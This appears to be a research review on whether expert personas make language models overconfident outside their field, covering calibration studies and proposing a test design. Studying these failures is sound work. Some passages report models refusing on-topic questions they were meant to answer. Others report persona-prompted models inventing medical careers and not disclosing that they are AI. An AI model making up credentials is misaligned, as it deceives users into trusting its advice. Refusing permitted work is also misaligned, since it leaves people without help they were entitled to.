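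The roles differ in credentials as well as profession. The surgeon's prompt described a "renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience at top medical centers", while the financial advisor had only "helped hundreds of clients". Both prompts give the model a false biography, so a model that repeats it is partly doing what the prompt asked. A prompt without a biography, such as "You are an expert cardiologist", might produce fewer such claims, but Diep didn't test one. The non-disclosure rate also overstates how often models made up a career, because an answer can omit that it comes from an AI without inventing any credentials.

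Models differed even more than roles did. Their averages across the four professions ranged from 2.8% to 74.2%, and larger models weren't reliably more open.

Diep then varied the neurosurgeon prompt. With the original wording, disclosure was 22.7% in this run. Describing the model as "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12.4%, and adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26.2%. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. With that addition, disclosure rose by more than 10 points in 12 of the 16 models, but changes across models ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of almost 90. Most of the models could evidently acknowledge being an AI without dropping the role, but a general instruction to be honest rarely got them to do so.

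In one conversation, a model playing the neurosurgeon claimed to have completed medical school and a six-year residency and performed thousands of operations, but also admitted to uncertainty and limits. Even if a reader took that modesty as a sign of good calibration, the invented career would still be a false reason to trust the advice. Diep asked only about the source and limits of the models' expertise, so there is no evidence on whether a model would cite a surgical career to support a tax answer. But a career claimed earlier stays in the conversation when the user moves on to tax.

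### Answering when the role should decline

Models often recognize where a role's knowledge ends but still answer questions beyond that point. In *CHARM*, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly answered 94% of yes-or-no questions about whether its character would know of something outside the character's world. Yet in 33.6% of cases, it recognized the boundary but, in a separate run, answered a factual question on the same topic instead of choosing the option to decline. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 50.3%. These roles are historical and fictional characters, however, and a real expert isn't obliged to refuse questions from another field.

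*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants with system prompts written for 21 narrow jobs, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed what the assistant should handle and instructed it to refuse everything else. The off-topic test used 3,351 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, which were plainly outside the job. The table shows results in English for some of the models.

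| Model | Off-topic questions refused | On-topic questions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.6% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.9% | 99.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 99.9% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.7% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% | 99.5% |

Twelve open-weight models from six families refused about 70% of the off-topic questions on average. GPT-4o mini and Mistral 24B also refused a quarter or more of the questions they were supposed to answer, so a high refusal rate isn't always a sign of good judgment. Lei and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen3 with and without reasoning before answering. Five were worse at refusing off-topic questions when they reasoned, and the 32-billion-parameter model's refusal rate fell from 96.5% to 37.9%.

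Lei and colleagues added a line after the user's question that directed the model back to its system prompt. This helped some models a great deal. Llama-3.3-70B refused 98.4% of off-topic questions instead of 69.7%, and it still accepted nearly all on-topic ones. But the same line caused Gemma-3-27B's acceptance of on-topic questions to fall from 74% to 37%.

These figures measure obedience to a rule, not confidence. An expert role usually comes with no rule about other subjects, so "You are an expert cardiologist" alone gives a model even less reason to decline a tax question. Refusal matters for spillover because a model that declines a question can't mislead the user with a confident answer. For an assistant with a narrow job, reliably declining questions outside that job would remove most of the problem without any change to the model's calibration.

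### How readers respond

Overconfident prose is most harmful when readers believe it. Diep cites a 2024 experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which an authoritative style increased people's trust in a conversational agent, and warning them beforehand that it might be inaccurate didn't reduce that trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) includes a survey of people who had talked to an advisor of mixed helpfulness. They rated language models as more persuasive than human advisors (5.3 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale) but equally incorrect (4.0 each). The groups were fairly small, with 78 and 53 people.

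Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) measured readers' own confidence in *It Matters How You Say It*. They gave 98 people 40 factual claims to judge as true or false. Participants first gave an answer and said whether they were unsure, somewhat sure or very sure. They could then ask for advice and revise both their answer and their confidence.

The researchers wrote the advice themselves in eight rhetorical patterns, with five claims for each. One pattern stated the key fact directly. Others used step-by-step reasoning, left out the crucial detail, added distracting context or included obvious absurdities. A pattern based on Socratic questioning gave no answer. For example, the advice for someone judging whether Phil Knight created the company ASICS was "How are Nike and ASICS connected?"

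Average accuracy rose from 56% to 72% after advice. Confidence rose under all eight patterns, including three that produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy: Socratic questioning, competing interpretations and distracting context. Participants liked distracting context best. The direct statement of fact ranked in the middle, although it was among the patterns that helped accuracy most.

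The advice may not have caused all the added confidence. A second look can make people surer by itself, and the study had no condition in which people reconsidered a claim without advice. Each claim also appeared with only one pattern, so some differences between patterns may come from the claims themselves. Sabouri and colleagues describe the work as exploratory for similar reasons.

If advice can make readers more confident without making them more accurate, a model in an expert role could do this with a tax answer even if its own stated confidence didn't rise. An experiment that recorded only the model's stated confidence would find no spillover, despite the unjustified increase in the reader's confidence.

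## How calibration varies by domain when no role is assigned

A model can be overconfident about tax with no role in its prompt. Suppose its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 5 points on cardiology questions and 18 points on tax questions, and a cardiologist role changes neither figure. Someone who tested the model only in that role would find it well calibrated in cardiology and overconfident about tax, and could mistake the difference for spillover even though the role had no effect.

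### Models compared with people

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave five models 10,000 yes-or-no questions. They used logical rules to combine facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, into questions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each model gave an answer and the probability that it was right. People recruited online did the same for ten questions each.

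The table shows the results in percent. The last two columns come from straight lines fitted to accuracy at each level of confidence.

| Who answered | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap | Accuracy when 100% sure | Accuracy when 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 94 | 59 | 43 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 94 | 30 | 80 | 54 |
| o1 | 73 | 95 | 22 | 86 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 86 | 23 | 83 | 68 |
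| Llama 3.2 3B | 61 | 94 | 33 | 65 | 58 |
| People | 66 | 70 | 4 | 81 | 76 |

Four of the five models had almost the same mean confidence, although their accuracy ranged from 35% to 73%. GPT-3.5 did worse than a coin flip, so it must have been systematically wrong about many of the questions.

When people were completely sure, they were about as overconfident as GPT-4o. As their confidence fell, they became better calibrated, and at 50% confidence they were right 54% of the time. But most of the models became worse calibrated as their confidence fell. When o1's confidence fell from 100% to 90%, its accuracy fell by about 28 points, so the gap between the two grew from 14 points to 32. Llama 3.2 was the only model whose gap didn't grow.

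Sun and colleagues interpret this as a strong form of the Dunning-Kruger effect. A person who sees the name of a Roman emperor may realize that they know little Roman history, but the researchers argue that a model has no comparable way to detect what was missing from its training data.

A simpler explanation is that the models compress their confidence estimates into the top of the scale. If a model gives 90% when the right figure is 58%, and 100% when it is 86%, its estimates are too high but still partly separate harder questions from easier ones. They did so only weakly, since confidence accounted for at most 8% of the variation in correctness.

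The models' overconfidence also affected people. In a second experiment, seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by about 6 points but raised their confidence more, so the gap between the two grew by 4.2 points, or by 7.6 points if they also saw the model's confidence. Unlike the advice experiment by Sabouri and colleagues, this one had a control group that reconsidered its answers without help.

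### Rare programming languages

Programming is useful for studying overconfidence in unfamiliar fields because a language's popularity roughly indicates how much of it a model saw in training. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) describes a test in which six models answered multiple-choice questions about 37 languages and gave their confidence in each answer. In a separate test, the models compared pairs of questions and picked the one they were more confident about, and the researchers turned those choices into scores with the methods used to rank chess players.

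According to the paper, models were more overconfident in rare programming languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, and well calibrated or underconfident in Python and JavaScript. Weaker models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, were also more overconfident than GPT-4o.

The paper's statistics only weakly support the conclusion that overconfidence is greatest where performance is worst. That pattern would produce a negative correlation between the two, but the main tables report a positive one (0.775), and according to the accompanying text, overestimation is higher in the domains where models do better. This may be because the tables, judging by their column labels, seem to report stated confidence minus the score from paired comparisons, which isn't a measure of overconfidence. The correlations for the six models are also identical to those for the 37 languages, down to the p-values, so one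 set is probably a copying error.

The researchers also gave a model different personas to stand in for different human participants, and found a similar correlation (0.712). This result has the same problem, and it doesn't show whether any persona made the model more confident.

### How chance can imitate poor self-knowledge

Even with the right statistics, a pattern like this could be an illusion. Psychologists have long disputed whether the Dunning-Kruger effect reflects poor self-knowledge or regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move toward the average. Mars attributes the effect to regression. The code paper does not resolve the question.

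Suppose a model would get 70% of questions right in each of ten programming languages if the tests were long enough. It always states 80% confidence, so its true overconfidence is 10 points in every language. With only ten questions per language, luck typically moves a score by about 14 points. The model scores 60% in five languages and 80% in the other five, and a researcher then tests all ten again with new questions.

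| Languages | Confidence | First test | Gap | Second test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five unlucky ones | 80 | 60 | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Five lucky ones | 80 | 80 | 0 | 70 | 10 |

The second test shows that the difference in overconfidence between languages in the first test was luck. The model seemed most overconfident where it was least competent because the researcher used the same scores both to sort the languages and to calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy.

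Sorting the languages with one set of questions and measuring the gap with another would solve the problem, as would sorting by something other than test scores. The code study also sorted languages by three popularity rankings, and it reports correlations with rarity between 0.68 and 0.80. Luck on the test can't produce that pattern. But the text describes these as correlations with overconfidence, while the table labels them as correlations with confidence, so their meaning is uncertain.

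Regression to the mean doesn't explain the results of Sun and colleagues either. They grouped answers by confidence, so random noise in confidence would make accuracy change more slowly than confidence, but for four of the five models it changed faster.

Another explanation is that the model's confidence doesn't respond to difficulty, which requires neither luck nor a special blindness to ignorance. If a model states 80% confidence in every programming language but is right 85% of the time in Python and 50% in COBOL, it is underconfident by 5 points in Python and overconfident by 30 in COBOL. Whatever psychologists call this miscalibration, it is real, and COBOL programmers have good reason to worry about it.

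### Subjects and question types in newer models

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they answered each question. The questions covered trivia, mathematics and logic puzzles. Another 201 questions, written in Marathi, covered local events in the Indian state of Maharashtra. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE).

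| Questions | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after | Claude, before | Claude, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.472 |
| Local Marathi | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.378 | 0.255 |

When models stated their confidence before answering, calibration error differed between subjects by a factor of two or more. When they stated it afterward, the difference was as much as sixfold for Claude. The language of the question mattered much less. Translating the trivia, mathematics and logic questions into Marathi never raised expected calibration error (ECE) by more than 0.051, but questions about local events had far higher ECE than ordinary trivia. This suggests that unfamiliar facts are a bigger problem than an unfamiliar language, although Kale notes that the local questions differed from the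 others in several ways. The limit of 450 tokens per response could also have cut some logic solutions short, which may have made those results worse.

The most extensive comparison by subject measures discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones), not calibration. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected answers and stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions. Discrimination was best in applied and professional subjects such as law, medicine and accounting (mean AUROC 0.750) and worst in formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). Difficulty doesn't explain the order, since the applied questions had the lowest accuracy.

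This pattern holds for the average model but is a poor guide to any particular one. When Cacioli split the questions in half at random, a model's profile across subjects in one half barely predicted its profile in the other (median correlation 0.16). Strong models make so few mistakes on MMLU that a typical profile is based on about 20 errors per subject group. A researcher would need many more errors than that to tell whether a cardiologist role had changed one model's AUROC in one subject or the difference was just noise.

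The type of question can matter as much as the subject. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports an ECE of only 0.033 for GPT-5.4 on multiple-choice questions about scientific mechanisms. On questions about whether a future advance was feasible, every model tested had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.31. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled nine (10%). Its estimates were still somewhat useful for choosing which conjectures to try (AUROC 0.714).

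Overconfidence isn't universal. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of exact words from books, and questions that nobody could answer without having seen a particular object or event. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial and word-recall questions.

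Some apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the test. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes corrections to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. On the corrected items, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 19% to 49%, and its calibration error fell from 74 to 45. Faulty answer keys are hardest to spot in obscure fields, so a model could look overconfident there partly because its correct answers were marked wrong.

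### Confidence unrelated to correctness

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten exam answers about happiness. The writers were 17, 28 and 45 years old, and the models had to match each answer to its writer. The accuracy, confidence and gap figures in the table come from the sessions with no extra context. The correlation between confidence and correctness also includes sessions where the prompt described the source of the answers or told the model to consider the writers' audience.

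| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | −27 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | +10 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | +1 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | +38 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | +60 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +65 | +0.02 |

Only Claude Fable 5 was significantly more confident when it was right, and the difference was small. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no relationship between confidence and correctness, and the other three models were more confident when they were wrong. So although GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no confidence gap on average, its confidence didn't help in deciding which answers to trust.

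The negative correlations are partly due to the texts. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer and the 45-year-old the most casual one, so a model that relied on the usual link between formality and age would be confident and wrong. The study shows that confidence can be a very poor guide to accuracy on misleading questions, but it used only three texts on one topic, so it can't show how often this happens.

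With no role assigned, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence and its accuracy ranged from about zero to 16 points across two tests. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that the model stated about 98% confidence on a question-answering test for AI agents and was right about 82% of the time. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a gap of 0.1 points on a test of telling AI-generated portraits from real ones.

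A single line of context can also shift the baseline. When Lee told Claude Fable 5 that the texts came from a community-college biology final, the model's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. Describing the texts as answers to a written survey had no effect.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Many current models can reason at length before they answer. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested whether this improves the models' judgment of certainty. They used statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the label and asked models to guess it.

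The best model without a search tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, guessed 48.7% of the IPCC's labels correctly, compared with 36.2% for three people with no expertise in climate science. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer made it assign higher labels, and beyond a modest amount of reasoning its accuracy stopped improving or fell. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search reached 89.3%. The researchers conclude that access to information matters more than reasoning, but the IPCC prints each label after its statement in public reports, so the model could have looked up the labels.

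This task measures how well a model estimates scientists' confidence. A model could guess that a statement is labeled "very high confidence" and be very unsure of that guess. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about whether reasoning makes models too sure of their own answers.

More direct evidence mostly suggests that reasoning improves calibration. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length, and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained to reason had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary version, though their accuracy was nearly the same. Calibration got worse when the researchers removed the steps in which models considered alternatives or went back over their work. Two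 of the six reasoning models have identical figures in all the results, so one set is probably a mistake, but the other models show the same pattern.

Reasoning can still make a model more confident in a wrong answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong however long they reasoned. On these, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini between the lowest and highest reasoning settings and by 2 points for Claude. This selection excludes every case in which longer reasoning corrected the answer, so the result can't show whether reasoning does more harm than good overall.

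In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then stayed about the same at high effort (0.121). *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found no significant effect of reasoning effort on a different task, in which models gave ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. These findings would be consistent if some reasoning helps and additional reasoning adds little.

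Hu and colleagues suspected that personas lead some models to reason step by step. If so, the length of reasoning could also distort a study of roles.

### Training on what a model already knows

Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) is the usual way to turn a general model into a specialist, but it can also make the model overconfident. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) traced this overconfidence to examples whose answers the model already knew.

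The standard training objective penalizes a model by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer. If a model already gives the correct option 80%, further training can't improve its accuracy on that question, because that option is already its top choice. But raising p from 80% to 99% cuts the penalty from 0.22 to 0.01, so training keeps pushing the probability up. On unfamiliar examples, the model has to learn the answer first, so accuracy and confidence rise together.

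Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on equal-sized sets of elementary science questions from OpenBookQA, varying the proportions of known and unknown material. With only known material, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising. Average confidence exceeded 85% even for wrong answers. Confidence separated right from wrong answers better after training on only unknown material (AUROC 0.85) than on only known material (0.77). Known material also worsened calibration on questions from outside the training set.

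The next table shows results after ordinary fine-tuning on OpenBookQA. The two ARC tests also cover school science, so they represent a small domain shift. The last four tests are groups of MMLU subjects and represent a large shift. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is the highest mean confidence consistent with the results. This sum equals the actual mean confidence if the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

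| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8 | 11.2 | 96.0 |
| ARC, easy | 84.1 | 13.5 | 97.6 |
| ARC, challenge | 79.1 | 18.0 | 97.1 |
| Business | 79.2 | 18.4 | 97.6 |
| Culture | 79.5 | 17.6 | 97.1 |
| History | 77.6 | 19.2 | 96.9 |
| Psychology | 73.5 | 23.4 | 96.9 |

ECE roughly doubled between the training subject and psychology. Judging by the last column, the model was probably about 97% confident in every subject even with no role in the prompt, so its calibration got worse wherever its accuracy was lower.

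The comparison leaves out Llama3-8B before fine-tuning, so some of this overconfidence may have been there already. The researchers also tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters. The problem could be worse in larger models because they have already learned more of what any training set contains.

Removing the known examples doesn't reliably improve calibration. Dropping a quarter of them improved it on the harder ARC questions but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Fine-tuning aimed at confidence can work much better, as Steyvers and colleagues found.

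### Trained as a specialist or told to be one

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine all its answers, so a model fine-tuned on medicine still uses those changed weights when someone asks it about tax. A role only adds text to the prompt, which the developer can delete. It gives the model no new training examples to overlearn, so the process Wang and colleagues describe can't explain why a role would raise confidence.

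The two could still interact. If the training examples all began with "You are an expert cardiologist", a model might learn to answer with very high confidence whenever a prompt includes that sentence, even in other fields. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The code study compared a base model with versions trained on one programming language or on eight. Its measure of the Dunning-Kruger effect was highest for the single-language versions (0.921, against 0.775 for the base model). But this measure is the same doubtful correlation discussed earlier, and the base model's figure appears to come from a different set of questions.

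Confusing specialist training with an assigned specialist role could greatly overstate spillover. Suppose a general model states 78% confidence on tax questions, a medically trained model states 90%, and the medical model states 92% when assigned a cardiologist role. Accuracy is 60% in all three cases. Comparing the general model with the medical model in its role would suggest 14 points of spillover, but 12 of them come from the training. Abdullahi and colleagues tested only medically trained models, and they avoided this mistake by giving the same models the same cases without a persona.

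## How to test for confidence spillover directly

A direct test would give one model several expert roles, ask it the same questions in each, and compare its confidence and accuracy with a no-role baseline. Published studies include most of these steps, but none seems to combine them. The design below is a proposal, and the results in its examples are invented.

### Roles, fields and controls

Luz de Araujo and colleagues have published one-sentence roles such as "You are an expert in biology", along with the question sets they used. In MMLU-Pro, health (818 questions) is closely related to biology (717), and business (789) to economics (844). Each of the four expert personas would answer questions from all four fields, giving it one home domain, one adjacent domain and two distant ones.

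Testing every persona on every field helps because some fields are easier than others. If a model already reports 95% confidence on business questions and 75% on health questions, a health expert persona can raise its confidence on business questions only slightly, so the persona's effect would seem to weaken with distance from health. Comparing the health and business expert personas on the same business questions avoids this problem because both have the same ceiling.

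Some of the controls add one feature of the expert prompt at a time.

| Control prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| No role | The baseline for spillover |
| "You are a helpful assistant" | Whether any role changes confidence |
| "Your name is Gustavo" | Whether an irrelevant personal detail does |
| "You are an expert" | Whether a claim of expertise does, with no field named |
| "You are a layman" | Whether a claim of ignorance lowers it |

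The no-role prompt needs checking because some chat templates add a role by default. The template for the Qwen2.5 models Kim and Kang tested adds "You are a helpful assistant", while the Llama-3 template adds no system prompt. A researcher who didn't check could end up comparing Qwen's expert personas with the helpful-assistant control and Llama's with the no-role control.

The layman role can also reveal a ceiling effect. If the expert roles leave stated confidence unchanged at 96% but the layman role lowers it to 80%, roles affect this model's stated confidence, and the expert roles may have had little room to raise it.

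Only the fieldless expert isolates the effect of the role's subject. Suppose a health expert is eight points more confident about economics than the model with no role. The expert prompt contains extra text, tells the model who it is, calls it an expert and names health, and any of these could have caused the rise. "You are an expert" shares everything except the named field, so subtracting its result leaves the effect of naming health:

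subject effect(p, d) = [conf(p, d) − acc(p, d)] − [conf(expert, d) − acc(expert, d)]

With any other control, the difference would also include the effect of the word "expert". Spillover itself should still be measured against the no-role baseline, because a developer usually chooses between adding a role and leaving it out.

The expert persona with no stated field isn't perfectly neutral, because a model may respond as if "expert" meant an expert in whatever the question is about. If so, this persona should behave like the health expert on health questions and like the business expert on business questions, and the crossed design would show that pattern.

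### Four patterns of results

The table shows how much each role might change the confidence gap from the no-role baseline, in percentage points. Accuracy is the same throughout, so the changes come entirely from confidence.

| Pattern | Health expert on health | Health expert on biology | Health expert on economics | Fieldless expert on economics | Subject effect on economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
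| Uniform rise | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 | 0 |
| Rise that fades with distance | +8 | +5 | +1 | +8 | −7 |
| Faithful fall outside the field | +8 | −2 | −12 | +8 | −20 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The manner prediction implies a uniform rise in confidence. The word "expert" causes the whole rise and naming health adds nothing, so the subject effect is zero. In the second pattern, confidence rises mainly in and near the role's field, so most of the spillover is in the adjacent domain. The third pattern fits the portrayal prediction, in which a health specialist becomes hesitant about economics. Mars's theory of transitive expert error suggests that the rise could instead peak in biology, where familiar vocabulary is most likely to mislead.

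The subject effect can't replace the spillover figure, because it is zero both when every expert role inflates confidence equally and when none does. It can also change how we interpret a uniform rise. If the fieldless expert had scored 0 on economics instead of +8, the subject effect would be +8, meaning that naming health had made the model more confident about economics. A developer could then avoid that increase by keeping the word "expert" and dropping the field.

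### Separating the answer from the rating

A role can widen the confidence gap by changing the answer or by changing how the model rates an answer it would have given anyway. To separate these effects, a researcher can collect answers with and without the role, then ask the model for its confidence in each set, both with and without the role. The example uses a health expert role on economics questions and shows mean stated confidence in percent.

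| | Rated without the role | Rated in the role |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given without the role (60% right) | 78 | 84 |
| Answers given in the role (59% right) | 80 | 86 |

In the top row, the role adds six points to the confidence rating. The answers are identical, so accuracy can't change and all six points are unjustified. In the left column, answers given in the role are rated two points higher even though one percentage point fewer are right, which adds three points to the gap between confidence and accuracy. Total spillover is nine points, six from the rating and three from the answers. Real results may not add up this way, because a model could be especially confident when it both answers and rates in the role.

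There are two published ways to ask for confidence in a separate step. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a prompt containing a question, the answer options and "an answer you previously provided", and the model picks one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Kim and Kang instead insert the answer into the model's own reply and let the model write only the probability. When they did this with models' own answers, average confidence changed by at most 2.2 points for any model on any question set, so the extra step causes little distortion.

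The inserted answer must keep its exact wording. Kim and Kang found that, on trivia questions, stated confidence differed by about 11 points between two accepted forms of the same correct answer. Using multiple-choice letters avoids this problem but also removes any effect the role has through longer or more assured explanations. A second version of the test could insert the full explanation to measure that effect.

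The answer also has to appear in the same place every time. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved an answer from the user's message to the model's own reply, average confidence rose by 18 points on a percentage scale and by 27 points on a scale of verbal categories. These averages cover all four options for each question, most of them wrong, so the effect may differ for answers a model would choose. A much smaller effect could still hide a three-point change caused by a role.

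"How likely is the answer above to be correct?" is a better question than one about "your previous answer", because a model that has just been given the role of a health expert might reasonably treat an answer it gave without the role as someone else's. The role prompt should still address the model as "you", unlike the third-person forecasts that Xu and colleagues used for their experts.

### What to record

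Researchers should record stated confidence and token-probability confidence separately, since a role might affect only one. They should compute the token score for the answer the model actually wrote, using the prompt that produced it. Otherwise, the different surrounding text can change both the level of the scores and how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which AUROC measures. In Kim and Kang's main experiment, the AUROC of token scores for identical answers was 0.568 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.757 in the original prompt. With multiple-choice letters, the corresponding shift averaged only 0.043, which is another reason to use that format.

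Researchers should also report the signed confidence gap, AUROC and the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. With answers grouped by confidence, the Brier score is approximately

Brier = calibration error − resolution + a(1 − a)

Here a is overall accuracy, and calibration error is the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy in each group. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies from group to group, so higher is better.

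Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, show that expected calibration error (ECE) can be misleading on its own. They compared recalibrated stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers on 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The ECE of stated confidence was low largely because it stayed close to average accuracy, and a role could improve ECE in the same way.

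The same study had a severe ceiling effect. When models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 ratings (about seven in eight) were 90 or higher, so an expert role could have raised those ratings by at most ten points.

Ghosh and colleagues also let the models answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is p − 2(1 − p), which is positive when p is above two-thirds. A model that is truly 90% sure should therefore always answer. But the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90% confidence or more. The passes could reflect doubt that didn't show up in the ratings, or a failure to understand the scoring. Adding this choice to the test would measure confidence in a way that depends less on the top of a rating scale.

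Questions must also be hard enough for the model to miss some. Ghosh and colleagues noted whether accuracy in a pilot fell between 25% and 80%, a reasonable target here too. Strong models make few mistakes on the original MMLU, and much of MMLU-Pro may also be too easy for current models. The corrected items in Humanity's Last Exam are an alternative, since Gemini 3 Pro answered only about half of them correctly.

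A pilot run used to choose hard questions shouldn't also serve as the no-role baseline. If a researcher keeps only the questions the model missed, regression to the mean will raise its score on a second attempt with any prompt. The researcher would then attribute that improvement to the role and underestimate spillover. Running the no-role prompt again on the chosen questions solves this.

### Changes in wording

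*Calibration Is Not Enough*, first published in January 2026, tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, including GPT-4o and open-weight models of up to 123 billion parameters. For each method, it used 1,000 test questions from each of four sets of open-ended factual questions. The study introduced three measures:

- Robustness is how little confidence changes when the prompt's wording changes but the answer's meaning doesn't.
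- Stability is how little it changes between differently worded answers with the same meaning.
- Sensitivity is how much more it differs between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones.

The researchers computed robustness as 1 minus the standard deviation of confidence across wordings of each question's prompt, averaged over questions. Most methods scored well on robustness and stability but poorly on sensitivity. Stated confidence had a sensitivity of only 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the question set, so it barely changed when the meaning of an answer changed. High robustness is weak evidence of quality, because a model that always gives 95% confidence would get a perfect robustness score. If stated confidence depends so little on the answer, a persona may affect it mainly by changing the rating directly rather than by changing the answer.

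Rewording the confidence question changed stated confidence more than rewording the request for an answer did. The average standard deviation was about nine points across seven versions of the question and 1.4 points across ten versions of the request. A test for spillover might need to detect an effect only a third the size of that nine-point variation.

The nine-point figure probably overstates the effect of small changes in phrasing. Some of the seven versions used verbal categories, which the researchers converted to numbers ("Likely" became 70%). One prompt about "certainty" uses a scale of 0 to 10, although the accompanying text describes it as 0 to 1. Changing the scale or key word affected confidence less than using verbal categories did, and larger models were more consistent than smaller ones.

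Other results depend on the model and on how different the questions are. Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number, a verbal label or a decision to answer or pass, and found that the three were barely correlated (0.13, −0.07 and 0.25). Their largest model had 7 billion parameters. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two similar requests for a number from 0 to 1 on 100 questions, using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a shift in level, since the correlation would be perfect even if one wording added 0.05 to every rating.

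A constant shift like that cancels out when a researcher compares roles using the same wording, but the size of a role's effect may depend on the wording. "How confident are you?" may lead the model to sound like an expert, while "What is the probability that the answer is correct?" focuses it on the answer. With only one wording, a researcher can't tell whether the role or its combination with that question caused the change.

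The test should use at least three phrasings of the confidence question and three of each role, such as "You are an expert in health", "Answer as a specialist in health" and "You have spent your career working in health". To avoid running all nine combinations on every question, a researcher could randomly assign one combination to each question and use it for every expert role. The controls would use matching phrasings where possible.

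### How many questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two conditions on the same questions. With one answer per question in each condition, it reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / δ²

δ is the difference to detect, and SD is the standard deviation of the per-question differences. The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance (power) of detecting a real difference of size δ.

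If the paired differences in confidence have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a three-point change takes 7.85 × 15² / 3², or about 200 questions. Accuracy is noisier because each answer is either right or wrong. If the role changes the correctness of 10% of answers, the difference is +1 or −1 on those questions and 0 on the rest, which gives a variance of about 0.10. Detecting a three-point change in accuracy then takes 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.03², or about 870 questions.

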